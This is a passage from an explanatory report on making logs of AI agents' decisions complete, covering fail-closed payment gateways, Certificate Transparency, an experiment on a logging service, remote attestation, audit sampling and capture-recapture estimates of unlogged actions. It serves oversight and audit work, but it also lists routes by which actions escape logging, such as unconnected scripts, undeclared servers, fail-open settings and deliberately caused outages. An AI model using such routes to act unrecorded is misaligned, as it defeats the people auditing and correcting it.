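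Strangers can do some of the checking instead. In *Transparent Electricity Pricing with Privacy* (2021), each user picks other users at random and checks their cryptographic proofs. If 10 of 1,001 users have faulty proofs and 50 honest users each check 10 others, the chance that none of them checks a faulty proof is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. This works when everybody knows who should have a proof. A bank would first need a list of applicants from somebody else, and most applicants would not want strangers to see it.

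### Privacy and trade secrets

A second record can look like surveillance, because an outside company that stored everything the bank's agent read and wrote could read the loan applications, watch the employees and work out how the bank prices its loans. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that organisations that share a system may be business competitors and reluctant to share information. The ledger in the Hearsay study would worry such firms because it kept the full text of the agent's exchanges with the model.

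The keeper doesn't have to be able to read the record. It could store a loan number, a time and a hash of everything else. At an audit, the bank would give its log entries to the regulator, who would hash them and compare the results with the keeper's. The bank would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise the keeper could guess the contents, because a computer can instantly hash all 1,000 possible loan amounts in whole hundreds up to €100,000. PeerReview can likewise substitute a hash for the parts of a message that the check doesn't need.

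The keeper still sees how many loans the bank makes and when. In Sello, anybody can see which service signed a receipt and which token it belongs to, though not what the agent did. Hashes also make matching stricter, because a single extra space produces a different hash. The rules in the Hearsay study could match text that had been shortened or spaced differently, which would not have been possible with hashes of whole messages. The bank and the keeper would have to agree on an exact format before the period begins.

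A leftover hash shows that an entry is missing, but not what the decision was. The regulator therefore needs the power to demand the files behind the leftover hashes, which is much less intrusive than reading every file.

The objection is weakest where the second record already exists. The payment operator records every transfer whether or not anybody audits the bank, so the regulator needs only access to the operator's data. The objection is strongest for advice and informal discussion. Recording every question that the head of lending asks a chatbot would require monitoring her devices, which would be just as intrusive if the questions were hashed afterwards.

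## Systems in which an unrecorded decision cannot take effect

An outside record may reveal a missing entry only weeks after the money has gone. A firm can instead build its systems so that a decision has no effect until the log has an entry for it. Suppose the bank's payment gateway is the only program that can send money out, and it pays out a loan only after confirming that the log has an entry for it. If the agent's software writes no entry for the €80,000 loan to applicant E, the money doesn't arrive, and E, who otherwise had little reason to complain about a missing entry, has a good reason to call the bank.

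The gateway is a choke point, a component that every decision of a given kind must pass through before taking effect. It is fail-closed, meaning it blocks an action when it can't confirm that the decision was recorded. A fail-open gateway would pay out the loan even without that confirmation.

### Complete mediation

This idea is much older than AI agents. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a 1972 report for the US Air Force, Anderson proposed that one mechanism should check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles of secure design, including complete mediation, the rule that a system must check every access to every object.

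The requirement that the check run every time is probably the hardest to meet. Anderson describes a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended the check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The computer's defenders could have counted the operating system as part of the checking mechanism, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely.

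A bank could easily make the same mistake if its gateway checks every ordinary loan but a repair script lets administrators resend failed payments without a log entry. Saltzer and Schroeder apply complete mediation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The bank therefore has to send the script's payments through the gateway too, or accept that anyone who can run the script can make an unlogged loan. It must also keep the password for the payment network inside the gateway, because an agent with its own copy could pay people directly.

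Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why refusal is the safer default. If a system allows only what it has explicitly permitted, a mistake tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon notices. If it allows everything except what it has explicitly forbidden, a mistake tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed. Similarly, customers complain when a logging fault stops a fail-closed bank from acting on decisions, but a fail-open bank may not notice that its log is missing entries. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a bank may have good reasons for an exception.

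For an AI agent, the designer must also decide how early to check. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checks at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. Early checks can catch a series of steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. However, each extra check is another component that must be impossible to bypass and simple enough to verify. If the log is meant to cover only payments, one check on outgoing payments is enough. Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine but not a whole system with a working agent, so there is little evidence yet on how well seven checks would work in practice.

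### How browsers enforce the logging of certificates

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, already makes an action conditional on a record. A certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers rely on certificates to tell a bank's real website from a copy. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Public logs let the bank look for certificates it never requested. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reports that several rogue certificates from the authority Symantec were found this way.

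Authorities use the logs because browsers reject certificates that come without proof of submission. The usual process has four steps:

1. The authority sends the logs a pre-certificate, which has the same content as the planned certificate but doesn't work in a browser.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, the receipt that promises publication, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate.
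4. When somebody visits the website, the browser checks the timestamps before it accepts the certificate.

The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate to have timestamps from two logs if it lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. If a certificate has no timestamps, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*. Treitz found that Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave also enforce logging.

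An authority that skips the logs therefore issues a certificate that is nearly useless for a public website. Nobody has to search for the omission, because the website's visitors encounter it. The check also runs in software the authority doesn't control.

### What the certificate logs can still miss

The browser checks only for a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate. A dishonest log operator could sign the timestamp and never add the certificate to the log. Requesting an inclusion proof would expose this, but none of the browsers that Treitz examined does so, partly because the request would reveal to the operator which website the person is visiting. Google instead collects timestamps from consenting Chrome users and checks whether the certificates were added to the logs.

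Treitz used automated proof software to test whether the system can always identify who caused a false certificate to be accepted. It can if the log is honest, but it needs Google's extra check if the log might be dishonest. Having users compare their views of the log is not enough, because a log that hides a certificate from everyone looks the same to all of them.

A certificate can also stay out of the logs if it is used where no browser checks for logging. Chrome enforces its logging rule only for authorities that it trusts by default (DeBlasio, 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*). A company can run its own authority for internal websites, install it on its employees' laptops and log nothing. The *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (Google Chrome, 2026) does not cover such private authorities.

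Until June 2026 the authority DigiCert let customers keep public certificates out of the logs, for example to avoid revealing a domain name. DigiCert (2026) announced that it would end this option because Chrome's rules would require authorities to log all public certificates from 15 June. Software other than browsers may check certificates less carefully. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* warns about apps that use a frozen list of logs. The list includes two imitation logs whose signing keys anyone can download, so anyone can make an unlogged certificate pass these apps' checks.

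Somebody who reads every log can therefore learn about nearly all the certificates that an up-to-date browser would accept. A criminal needs one of these to fool the browser's users, so the system works well for its purpose. But the logs don't show how many certificates exist. Wu and Zhang note that a transparency log needs an outside rule about what to submit, and here the browsers supply it. Similarly, a bank's payment gateway would ensure an entry for every loan that needs the gateway, but not for any others.

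### Write first, answer second

Certificate logs sign before they publish. Shaw tested a stricter order on Oathpost, the service that rules on AI agents' requests to use tools. Oathpost returns a ruling only after the database has stored the entry on disk. If any step fails, it returns an error instead.

Many systems return a decision before they record it. Shaw mentions one that refuses an action when it can't reach a decision, but writes the record only after it has answered. Shaw also mentions one whose queue of audit records silently lost data in real use. Records can also disappear when several programs write at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a ledger of agents' actions lost 9.66% of its records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Oathpost prevents such collisions by adding entries to each customer's log one at a time.

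For the main experiment, Shaw sent Oathpost about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds and broke something partway through. There were 13 kinds of fault, including a crashed database, a cut network connection, a full disk and a crash of Oathpost itself. With five runs of each, and five without a fault, this made 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Shaw compared the log with the test program's own list of answers:

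| What the test program received | Requests | Requests with an entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling | 125,112 | 125,112 |
| An error | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |

Every ruling that reached the test program was in the log exactly once. When the disk filled up, Oathpost kept working for a few seconds in the remaining space and then refused every request. Service resumed within a second of Shaw freeing some space.

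The absence of failures in 125,112 rulings is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those rulings were never at risk of being lost. In the control experiment with the weaker database setting, all seven lost rulings had gone out between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after the command that crashed the database. The number of crashes therefore matters more than the number of requests, and Shaw repeated most faults only five times.

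The whole experiment also ran on one laptop, and Shaw wrote both Oathpost and the program that checked it. The results are good evidence that the order of steps works as intended, but they give little evidence about how often a large installation would fail. Shaw also assumed an honest operator. At times several hundred of the newest entries had no signed checkpoint yet, so a dishonest operator could have deleted them.

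### Why the log lists decisions and not actions

The table includes 288 entries for rulings that the test program never received. Another 4,548 rulings, 3.6% of those returned, arrived more than two seconds after the request. An agent's software normally stops waiting by then, and under a fail-closed rule it would have abandoned the action. An "allow" entry in the log therefore doesn't prove that the action took place.

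No design can remove this gap entirely, because a connection can always fail after the entry is on disk and before the answer arrives. A system that writes the entry before it answers will therefore log some actions that never happened. That does much less harm to a claim of completeness than answering first, which lets some actions happen without an entry. For loans, comparing the log with the payment operator's record would reveal the extra entries.

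Shaw also tested the software that sits inside the agent and obeys the rulings. In 17,810 calls, no action under a fail-closed rule went ahead without a recorded permission, even though the database, the cache or Oathpost crashed in most of the runs. However, Oathpost is fail-open unless the customer changes the setting, which means that if no ruling arrives, the agent acts anyway and its software saves a note that it did so. A bank could therefore install Oathpost and still let its agent make loans without a ruling.

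Shaw also assumes that every governed action goes through Oathpost, so a tool that a programmer forgot to connect would leave no entries.

### What remote attestation can show

A regulator outside the bank can't see whether the gateway is running the fail-closed version of its software. Remote attestation is a way for hardware to report what code a machine runs. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it, and a security chip adds the hash to a running value m:

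`m_new = H(m_old || hash of the next program)`

As in a log's hash chain, the final value depends on all the programs and their order. The regulator sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs the final value together with this number, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The regulator checks the signature and compares the value with the one for the software she has approved. The random number prevents the bank from passing off an old report as new.

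A match shows that the machine started with the approved software. If the hashes also cover the settings, the regulator can tell whether the bank has switched the gateway to fail-open. She still has to assume that she reviewed the code well, that nobody took over the program after it started, and that the bank cannot extract the chip's key.

Attestation can show that a machine logs its decisions, but it can't rule out decisions made on other machines. Suppose the bank declares ten servers and the regulator receives ten valid reports. An eleventh server running different software would send no report, and the regulator wouldn't know to expect one, so inspectors would have to find it.

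Attestation is more useful when combined with a choke point. The payment operator could accept only orders signed with a key held inside an attested machine. The eleventh server could still decide on loans, but it couldn't pay them out through the operator. However, it could pass its decisions to one of the ten approved servers. The log would then have an entry for each loan but wouldn't show where the decision came from.

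### A payment, a training run and a spoken order

How much a choke point can cover depends on who controls the point where a decision takes effect. When a bank lends to a customer of another bank, the payment operator controls that point. A regulator could require the operator to reject every loan payment without a receipt from the log. The rule would also cover loans that an undeclared model had approved, because those payments go through the operator too.

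The bank might try to avoid the rule by labelling the loan a refund. The operator could respond by requiring a receipt for every payment above €10,000, whatever its stated purpose. The rule would still not cover loans paid into accounts on the bank's own books.

A change to a model's training usually takes effect inside the firm that makes it. An AI developer might promise to log every such change, such as new training examples or a new rule for scoring the model's answers. The developer can set up its computers to start a training run only if the log already contains the hashes of the code, data and settings. An engineer who forgets the entry gets an error message. The check also has to cover anything the run reads later, or somebody could edit the scoring rule halfway through while the log still had the hash of the old one.

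But the developer controls the computers, the check and the log, so its managers can make exceptions. A team could also train the model on rented machines and copy the result back. It would help to add a second check at release, so that the developer's public servers load a model only if the log links the model's hash to a recorded training run. Outsiders could verify this if the servers' attestation reports included that hash. A model used only by the developer's own staff would not have to pass this check.

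A spoken order may take effect without passing through any point that anyone controls. Suppose a branch manager asks a chatbot about restaurant loans, and it advises against them. Over lunch, she tells a loan officer, Ruiz, to turn down the next few applications. Ruiz enters the refusals in the lending system, which logs them as his decisions. The system could require him to declare any AI advice first, but he may not know that the manager consulted a chatbot. If she tells him to leave the applications in the pile instead, he enters no refusal for the system to log.

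### Speed, outages and competition

A firm can lose business because of a fail-closed rule. In Shaw's tests, one customer's log could keep up with a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions) while Oathpost answered 99% of requests within half a second. Each new entry must wait for the previous one, which takes about 13 milliseconds. Only about 2.5 of these are spent waiting for the disk, and the rest are spent mostly on exchanges with the database and preparing the entry.

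Distance makes this much worse. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, Oathpost delivered about one decision a second. The delay is a problem for a bank that wants an independent keeper to confirm each entry before the loan goes ahead. At 13 milliseconds per entry, the log can accept about 77 entries a second. If each entry also had to wait 50 milliseconds for the keeper, the rate would fall to about 16.

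Slowness is a weak objection to using the log for loans. At 58.5 decisions a second, it could record about 5 million a day, while the bank in the example makes 400 large loan decisions a month. The objection is much stronger for a trading firm that may need thousands of decisions a second. Separate logs help: four customers, each with their own copy of Oathpost, together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer. Shaw also suggests storing several entries with a single disk write, but hasn't tested it.

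Outages matter more to the bank. Oathpost needs its database, its cache, its policy engine and its own server. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are up only 99.6% of the time, so a fail-closed bank couldn't make decisions for about 35 hours a year. A competitor with a fail-open system could keep lending during those hours. After a single afternoon's outage, the bank's managers might well switch to fail-open permanently.

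The bank can limit the disruption by applying the rule only to channels where a mistake is serious and a delay does little harm. Tracekit, another system that Shaw describes, lets a firm set the rule separately for each class of tool. The bank could make loans above €10,000 fail-closed, because an applicant can usually wait another hour for €80,000. It could let its agent answer questions about opening hours whether or not the log is working.

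Some high-stakes actions should never wait for the log. For example, if an agent is sending money to the wrong people, the command that stops it has to work even when the database is down. For such actions, the bank can save a note on the local machine first and add it to the log later, as Oathpost does in its fail-open setting. The regulator should look closely at these notes, because somebody who wants to act without a ruling could cause an outage on purpose.

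Competition matters less when all competitors must pass the same check. Certificate authorities compete for customers, but none can win business by offering quicker, unlogged certificates for public websites, because browsers would reject such certificates from any issuer. Similarly, a payment operator that serves every bank could apply one rule to all of them. If each bank runs its own gateway, any bank can gain an advantage by secretly making its gateway fail-open. Banks could then ask each other for attestation reports, which would show the gateway's software and settings without revealing anything about the bank's loans.

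Even a shared choke point needs a rule for long failures. Google Chrome stops requiring certificates to be logged if a browser has gone 70 days without a new list of approved logs, since an old list might lead it to reject valid certificates from newer logs. The payment operator would have to decide how long to hold back loans while a bank's log is down. It should decide before the first outage, because banks will ask for exceptions once customers are waiting for their money.

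## How auditors test for missing entries

Many decisions never pass through a payment gateway, and even when they do, somebody has to check that the gateway works. Financial auditors also have to look for missing entries, because a company can leave debts out of its accounts to look healthier than it is. Most of their methods also work on decision logs.

### Completeness and the direction of testing

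Managers who publish accounts make claims about them, which auditors call assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lists occurrence and completeness as separate assertions. Zhao and colleagues note that the international standard ISA 315 makes the same distinction.

An auditor tests completeness by picking evidence from outside the books, such as a delivery note, and looking for the matching entry. Accountants call this tracing. The reverse is vouching, which tests occurrence by starting from an entry in the books and looking for evidence that the event happened.

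Suppose the bank paid out 420 loans above €10,000 in March and logged 400 of them. An auditor who starts from the log could match all 400 entries to payments and still miss the other 20 loans, because they aren't in the log. If she instead picks 50 payments at random from the payment operator's list, she has about a 93% chance of picking at least one of the 20.

The right direction for testing depends on what the company would want to hide. Auditors worry more that a company has invented sales or left out debts than the reverse. A bank that has promised human approval has a reason to leave out the loans nobody approved, so its auditor should mostly trace from loans to the log. Checking more log entries wouldn't make up for testing in the wrong direction. The PCAOB likewise warns that more of the same evidence can't compensate for its poor quality.

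### The search for unrecorded liabilities

Auditors call their standard hunt for missing debts the search for unrecorded liabilities. Suppose a furniture maker closes its books on 31 December and reports that it owes its suppliers €900,000. The auditor arrives in February and works through four steps:

1. **Later payments.** She lists what the company paid out in January and February and finds out what each large payment was for. If it paid €60,000 on 20 January for timber that arrived on 18 December, it already owed that money at the end of the year, so the December books should include it.
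2. **Unmatched delivery notes.** She looks for December deliveries without an invoice. The company may have received the goods and not entered the debt because the bill hadn't come yet.
3. **Suppliers' statements.** She asks suppliers to tell her directly what the company owes them. She includes busy suppliers to whom the company reports owing nothing, since a missing bill makes the recorded debt too small.
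4. **Cut-off checks.** She takes the deliveries from the last days of December and the first days of January and checks that each is in the right year.

The search works because a debt has consequences that the company can't easily suppress. It can leave the timber out of its December books, but the supplier will still want the money. Many AI decisions have consequences too, so the auditor of a decision log can start from something that happened and look for the decision behind it:

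| Financial audit | Audit of a decision log for March |
|---|---|
| Later payments | Take loans paid and staff dismissed in early April, and look for decisions the bank made in March |
| Unmatched delivery notes | List signed contracts, dismissal letters and new software versions that have no matching log entry |
| Suppliers' statements | Ask loan brokers and contractors which decisions they received from the bank |
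| Cut-off checks | Compare the dates of entries around 31 March with the dates in outside documents |

The quality of the test depends on who wrote the list of outcomes. The payment operator has a list of payments, and the other party to a contract has a copy of it. The bank writes its own payroll, but it may also have to report to a tax or social insurance office when employees leave. For software, the auditor can hash the program running on the bank's servers and look for a release decision with the same hash. This checks only the current version, so she could miss an earlier version that ran for two hours on 9 March.

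The auditor should collect outside lists herself where she can. If the bank gives her a file it received from the payment operator, the PCAOB requires her to find out how the bank obtained and handled the file. She must also test either whether the bank changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. She should get a copy or a checkpoint of the log before she tells the bank which outcomes she has chosen. Otherwise, the bank could add the missing entries first.

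An auditor can't tell from an outcome alone whether an AI system took part. Suppose a bank dismissed twelve people in March and its log of AI decisions has entries for nine of them. Managers may have chosen the other three unaided or used a ranking from an undeclared tool, so the auditor can't conclude that entries are missing. If the log had to cover every dismissal, with a field for any AI advice, the three missing entries would be clear omissions, but the auditor would still have to trust what managers wrote in that field.

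### How much a sample can show

The auditor can check every outcome if software can compare the records, and the PCAOB names automation as one reason to check them all. She needs a sample when a person must read each file, for example to determine whether a payment labelled "refund" was really a loan.

Suppose an independent list has 100,000 outcomes. She draws 300 at random and finds a log entry for every one. If a share p of the outcomes has no entry, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^300. She looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

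`(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01`

She can therefore state with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding an entry for all 300 outcomes would be less than 5%. When every outcome in a sample of n has an entry, the upper limit is about 3/n. If one of the 300 had no entry, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but here it means 1,000 decisions. The same sample is also very unlikely to find a small number of hidden ones:

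| Hidden decisions among 100,000 | Chance that 300 draws include at least one | Chance that 3,000 draws include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | almost 100% |

An auditor would have to sample about 26,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten hidden ones. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect software that regularly loses entries, but it is likely to miss a manager who leaves ten favours out of the log.

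An auditor can improve her chances of finding missing entries by deliberately checking some outcomes, such as every loan above €500,000 and every payment to a manager's relative. But the PCAOB doesn't count this as sampling and doesn't let auditors project the results onto the rest. She would have to report two findings, for example that none of the 200 largest loans was missing from the log and that the rate of missing entries among the others was probably below 1%.

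These figures cover only outcomes on the list. Suppose the bank also paid 5,000 loans into accounts held at the bank itself and logged none of them. The payment operator never saw those loans, so the sample of 300 would still show no missing entries, although nearly 5% of all the loans were missing from the log. Overlaps between several incomplete records can sometimes help estimate such a gap, but a bigger sample from the same list can't.

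### Testing the logging itself

A sample with no missing entries doesn't prove that the logging system works, since a faulty system may not have lost any in the period sampled. *The Auditor's Responses to the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2010), a standard the PCAOB has since replaced, tells auditors to test a control directly and not to infer that it works from the absence of errors. Most decision logs exist only in electronic form, and the standard adds that the value of such evidence usually depends on the controls over its accuracy and completeness.

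If the bank's payment gateway is supposed to be fail-closed, the auditor can disconnect the log from a test copy of the gateway and try to pay out a loan. If the money goes through, the gateway is fail-open. Under the same standard, an auditor who relies on a control needs evidence that it worked during the whole period. So she would also need the history of the gateway's settings, because the bank could have made unlogged loans during a single afternoon in fail-open mode.

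She can also plant transactions. With the consent of a few senior managers, she sends 50 invented loan applications through the bank's website, branches and brokers, and arranges for the bank to cancel any approved loans before paying them out. She then checks the log for each application. Because she knows what she sent, she doesn't depend on anybody else's list, and she can test refusals, which leave no payment to trace. If all 50 applications have entries, the log is probably missing fewer than 6% of applications of this kind. But a manager who hides loans to friends may still log a stranger's application, so planted transactions are better at finding broken software than deliberate concealment.

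Planting can test auditors too. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with a complete set of records that contains known violations, deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened log, and scoring the auditors' verdicts. They haven't run this test. It would be useful because an auditor who finds no omissions at a real bank never learns how many she missed.

### Surprise visits, access rights and interviews

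Under PCAOB's 2010 standard, auditors should make some of their work unpredictable. They can arrive unannounced, change the dates and branches they examine, or test items they would normally consider too small. At the bank, that could mean reading the files for loans of €9,500, just below the approval threshold. Surprise is most useful when people could otherwise prepare for the inspection. Carnival relied on knowing where inspectors would go when it sent teams to its ships ahead of them. But watching a loan officer for a morning provides evidence only about that morning, and PCAOB points out that people may work differently while being observed.

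An auditor can review access rights to find ways of acting without being logged, whether or not anyone has used them. She lists every person and program that can send money, sign contracts, change the payroll or release software, and checks whether the log would record each action. If a bank has 14 accounts that can send payments and only 11 are connected to the log, it has to explain the other three. The auditor may find no missing entries this way, but she learns which payments to trace next.

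A software inventory does the same for AI tools. The bank compiles the inventory, so the auditor has to test it like any other information the bank provides. She can compare it with invoices from AI providers and with employees' expense claims. Neither comparison would reveal free tools or private accounts.

Interviews are the weakest of these tests on their own. The 2010 standard ranks them below observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control herself. The PCAOB doesn't accept interviews alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. Interviews are still worth doing early because they can reveal channels the auditor hadn't thought of. For example, she could ask a loan officer what the branch does when the lending system is down. If he says everyone uses a chatbot and types in the results later, she knows that a matching entry for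 every loan would do very little to prove the log is complete.

The signed statements that auditors obtain from management add little evidence that a log is complete, but they make a named person responsible for the claim, so they should be specific. A signed list of every AI system that influences lending, every channel for paying out loans and every known logging failure leaves much less room to argue about scope than "Our log is complete". If an undeclared model turns up later, the regulator may be able to penalise the false statement itself, as US prosecutors do with false oil record books.

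### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors usually give one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the log has an entry, in all material respects, for every loan above €10,000 that the bank paid out in March." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and states a negative conclusion, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that entries are missing." An auditor who looked in few places could truthfully write that, so readers need to know what the auditor did.

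Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage. The 95% confidence in the sampling example covers random error in one sample from one list. An auditor's opinion also depends on her judgment of the controls, the outside records and the honesty of the people she interviewed.

Auditors give an opinion rather than a guarantee because evidence can mislead even careful auditors. They examine samples in limited time, and several employees may agree on a false story. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in detecting forged documents, although they must follow up signs of forgery. To guarantee that a decision log was complete, an auditor would also have to know every channel through which a decision could take effect, including any the bank had concealed.

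The phrase "in all material respects" is harder to apply to a decision log than to accounts. An omission is material if it could change what a reasonable reader would do. In accounts, that often depends on the amount of money, so a missing €200 bill is rarely material. But in a decision log, one missing decision to switch off human review could matter more than 500 missing entries about small overdrafts. The regulator and the auditor should agree beforehand which omissions are material. If a single missing entry would be material, finding no omissions in a sample of 300 can't support reasonable assurance by itself. The auditor would have to match every outcome to an entry or show that no decision could take effect without one.

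An auditor should sometimes refuse the job. Zhao and colleagues explain that ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, requires auditors to check at the outset whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. The claim "We log every consequential decision" would fail this test, but "the log has an entry for every loan paid from the bank's accounts in March" could pass if the auditor can obtain records of all those payments.

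### The audits promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the outsider's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

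Neither that account nor *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions decision logs or a test of their completeness. The audits might still cover them. If a developer counts a log of its agents' actions among its controls, the auditor would have to assess whether the log works as intended, but the developer defines what that means. The companies also promised to ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An auditor can hardly confirm this from a log that might omit a break-in.

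The White House has since said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that wanted a meaningful test of its log could use the January standards to define the log's scope and name the outside records that the auditor should trace to the log.

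The accord also doesn't specify who may do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define auditors' qualifications, the requirements for independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from within the same industry, adds that a credible audit market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

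Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. An auditor could truthfully report that every control on a company's public chatbot worked as intended, even if the agents that write the company's code kept no log.

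## Estimating how many actions no log recorded

An auditor who samples from a list of outcomes learns nothing about outcomes that aren't on the list. But if she has two or more incomplete lists, she can sometimes use their overlap to estimate how many outcomes are missing from all of them. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count wild animals.

### From fish to log entries

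A biologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake nets 100, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80 fish, and 20 of them have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, so the lake holds about 400.

Two logs of the same AI agent can serve as the two catches. Suppose one log holds 200 actions, another holds 150, and 120 actions are in both, so together they hold 230 different actions. The first log has 120 of the 150 actions in the second, or 80%. If it also has 80% of everything the agent did, the agent took 250 actions:

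`estimated total = n1 × n2 / m = 200 × 150 / 120 = 250`

Here n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two logs and m is the overlap. About 20 actions are therefore in neither log.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give a version of the formula that is less biased for small numbers, along with its variance:

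`estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1`

`variance = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))`

For the two logs, the total is again about 250, with a simple 95% interval of 237 to 262, which would leave between 7 and 32 actions in neither log. This interval accounts for chance but not for wrong assumptions. The method assumes that the auditor matches records correctly, that every action could have appeared in either log, and that the logs are independent, meaning that an action in one log is no more likely than any other to be in the second.

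### Two ways to get the wrong total

| Situation | First log | Second log | In both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 200 | 150 | 120 | 250 | 250 |
| 50 more actions used a channel that neither log covers | 200 | 150 | 120 | 250 | 300 |
| The logs tend to catch the same actions | 200 | 150 | 140 | 214 | 250 |

In the second row, the agent also took 50 actions through a script that writes to neither log. The three counts don't change, so the estimate stays at 250, and even the top of the interval is far below the true total of 300.

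The logs in the third row might share a network connection, so both lose whatever happens while it is down. Together they hold 210 different actions, and the estimate implies that only 4 are missing when the real number is 40. The 95% interval also shrinks from about 25 actions wide to 10, so the worse estimate looks more precise. If each log instead works best when the other is failing, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

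### An assumption the data can't test

An auditor can't find out from two logs whether they are independent. In the first row of the table, 80 actions are only in the first log, 30 are only in the second, and 120 are in both. Suppose the odds of being in the second log are θ times as high for actions in the first log as for other actions. Then

`actions in neither log = θ × 80 × 30 / 120 = θ × 20`

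If the two lists are independent, θ = 1 and 20 actions are missing. If θ = 3, 60 are missing, and the three counts fit both values of θ equally well. Lum and Ball (2015) explain in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that two lists provide only three counts, too few to estimate both the dependence and the total.

With a third list, an analyst can estimate the dependence between pairs of lists, but she has to assume something about all three together. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that some untestable assumption always remains, and that models which fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They reanalysed four lists of civilians killed in Kosovo in 1999, which together recorded 4,400 deaths. When they assumed that two of the lists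 were independent, because separate teams had interviewed refugees in much the same places, they estimated about 9,700 deaths. A standard assumption about all four lists gave about 16,900. They advise analysts not to publish an estimate if they can't justify an assumption from how the lists were made.

Official records of killings by US police have the same problem. In *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, Banks, Couzens and Planty compared two federal lists covering eight years and estimated 7,427 killings, 28% of them on neither list. They acknowledge that the lists weren't independent, since some states used the same reporting channels for both, and describe adjustments for this. Lum and Ball thought the total was still too low because a killing that made the news was more likely to reach both lists. Using the dependence found between lists of killings in five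 other countries, they estimated about 10,000 killings, 47% of them on neither list. Their estimate is reliable only if American lists overlap in the same way as lists from countries such as Colombia and Syria.

Adding a different kind of list helped more than improving the formula. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the national death register for 2015 with a list The Guardian had compiled from news reports. The Guardian's list had 599 police killings that the register had missed or classified as something else. The register had 36 that The Guardian's list lacked, and 487 were in both. The formula added an estimated 44 that were in neither. Both sources depend partly on what the police report, so 44 may be too low. The researchers couldn't match 95 of The Guardian's cases to a death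 record. They assumed the register had missed these at the same rate as the others, which accounts for 52 of the 599. The remaining 547 are individual cases that need no statistical assumption.

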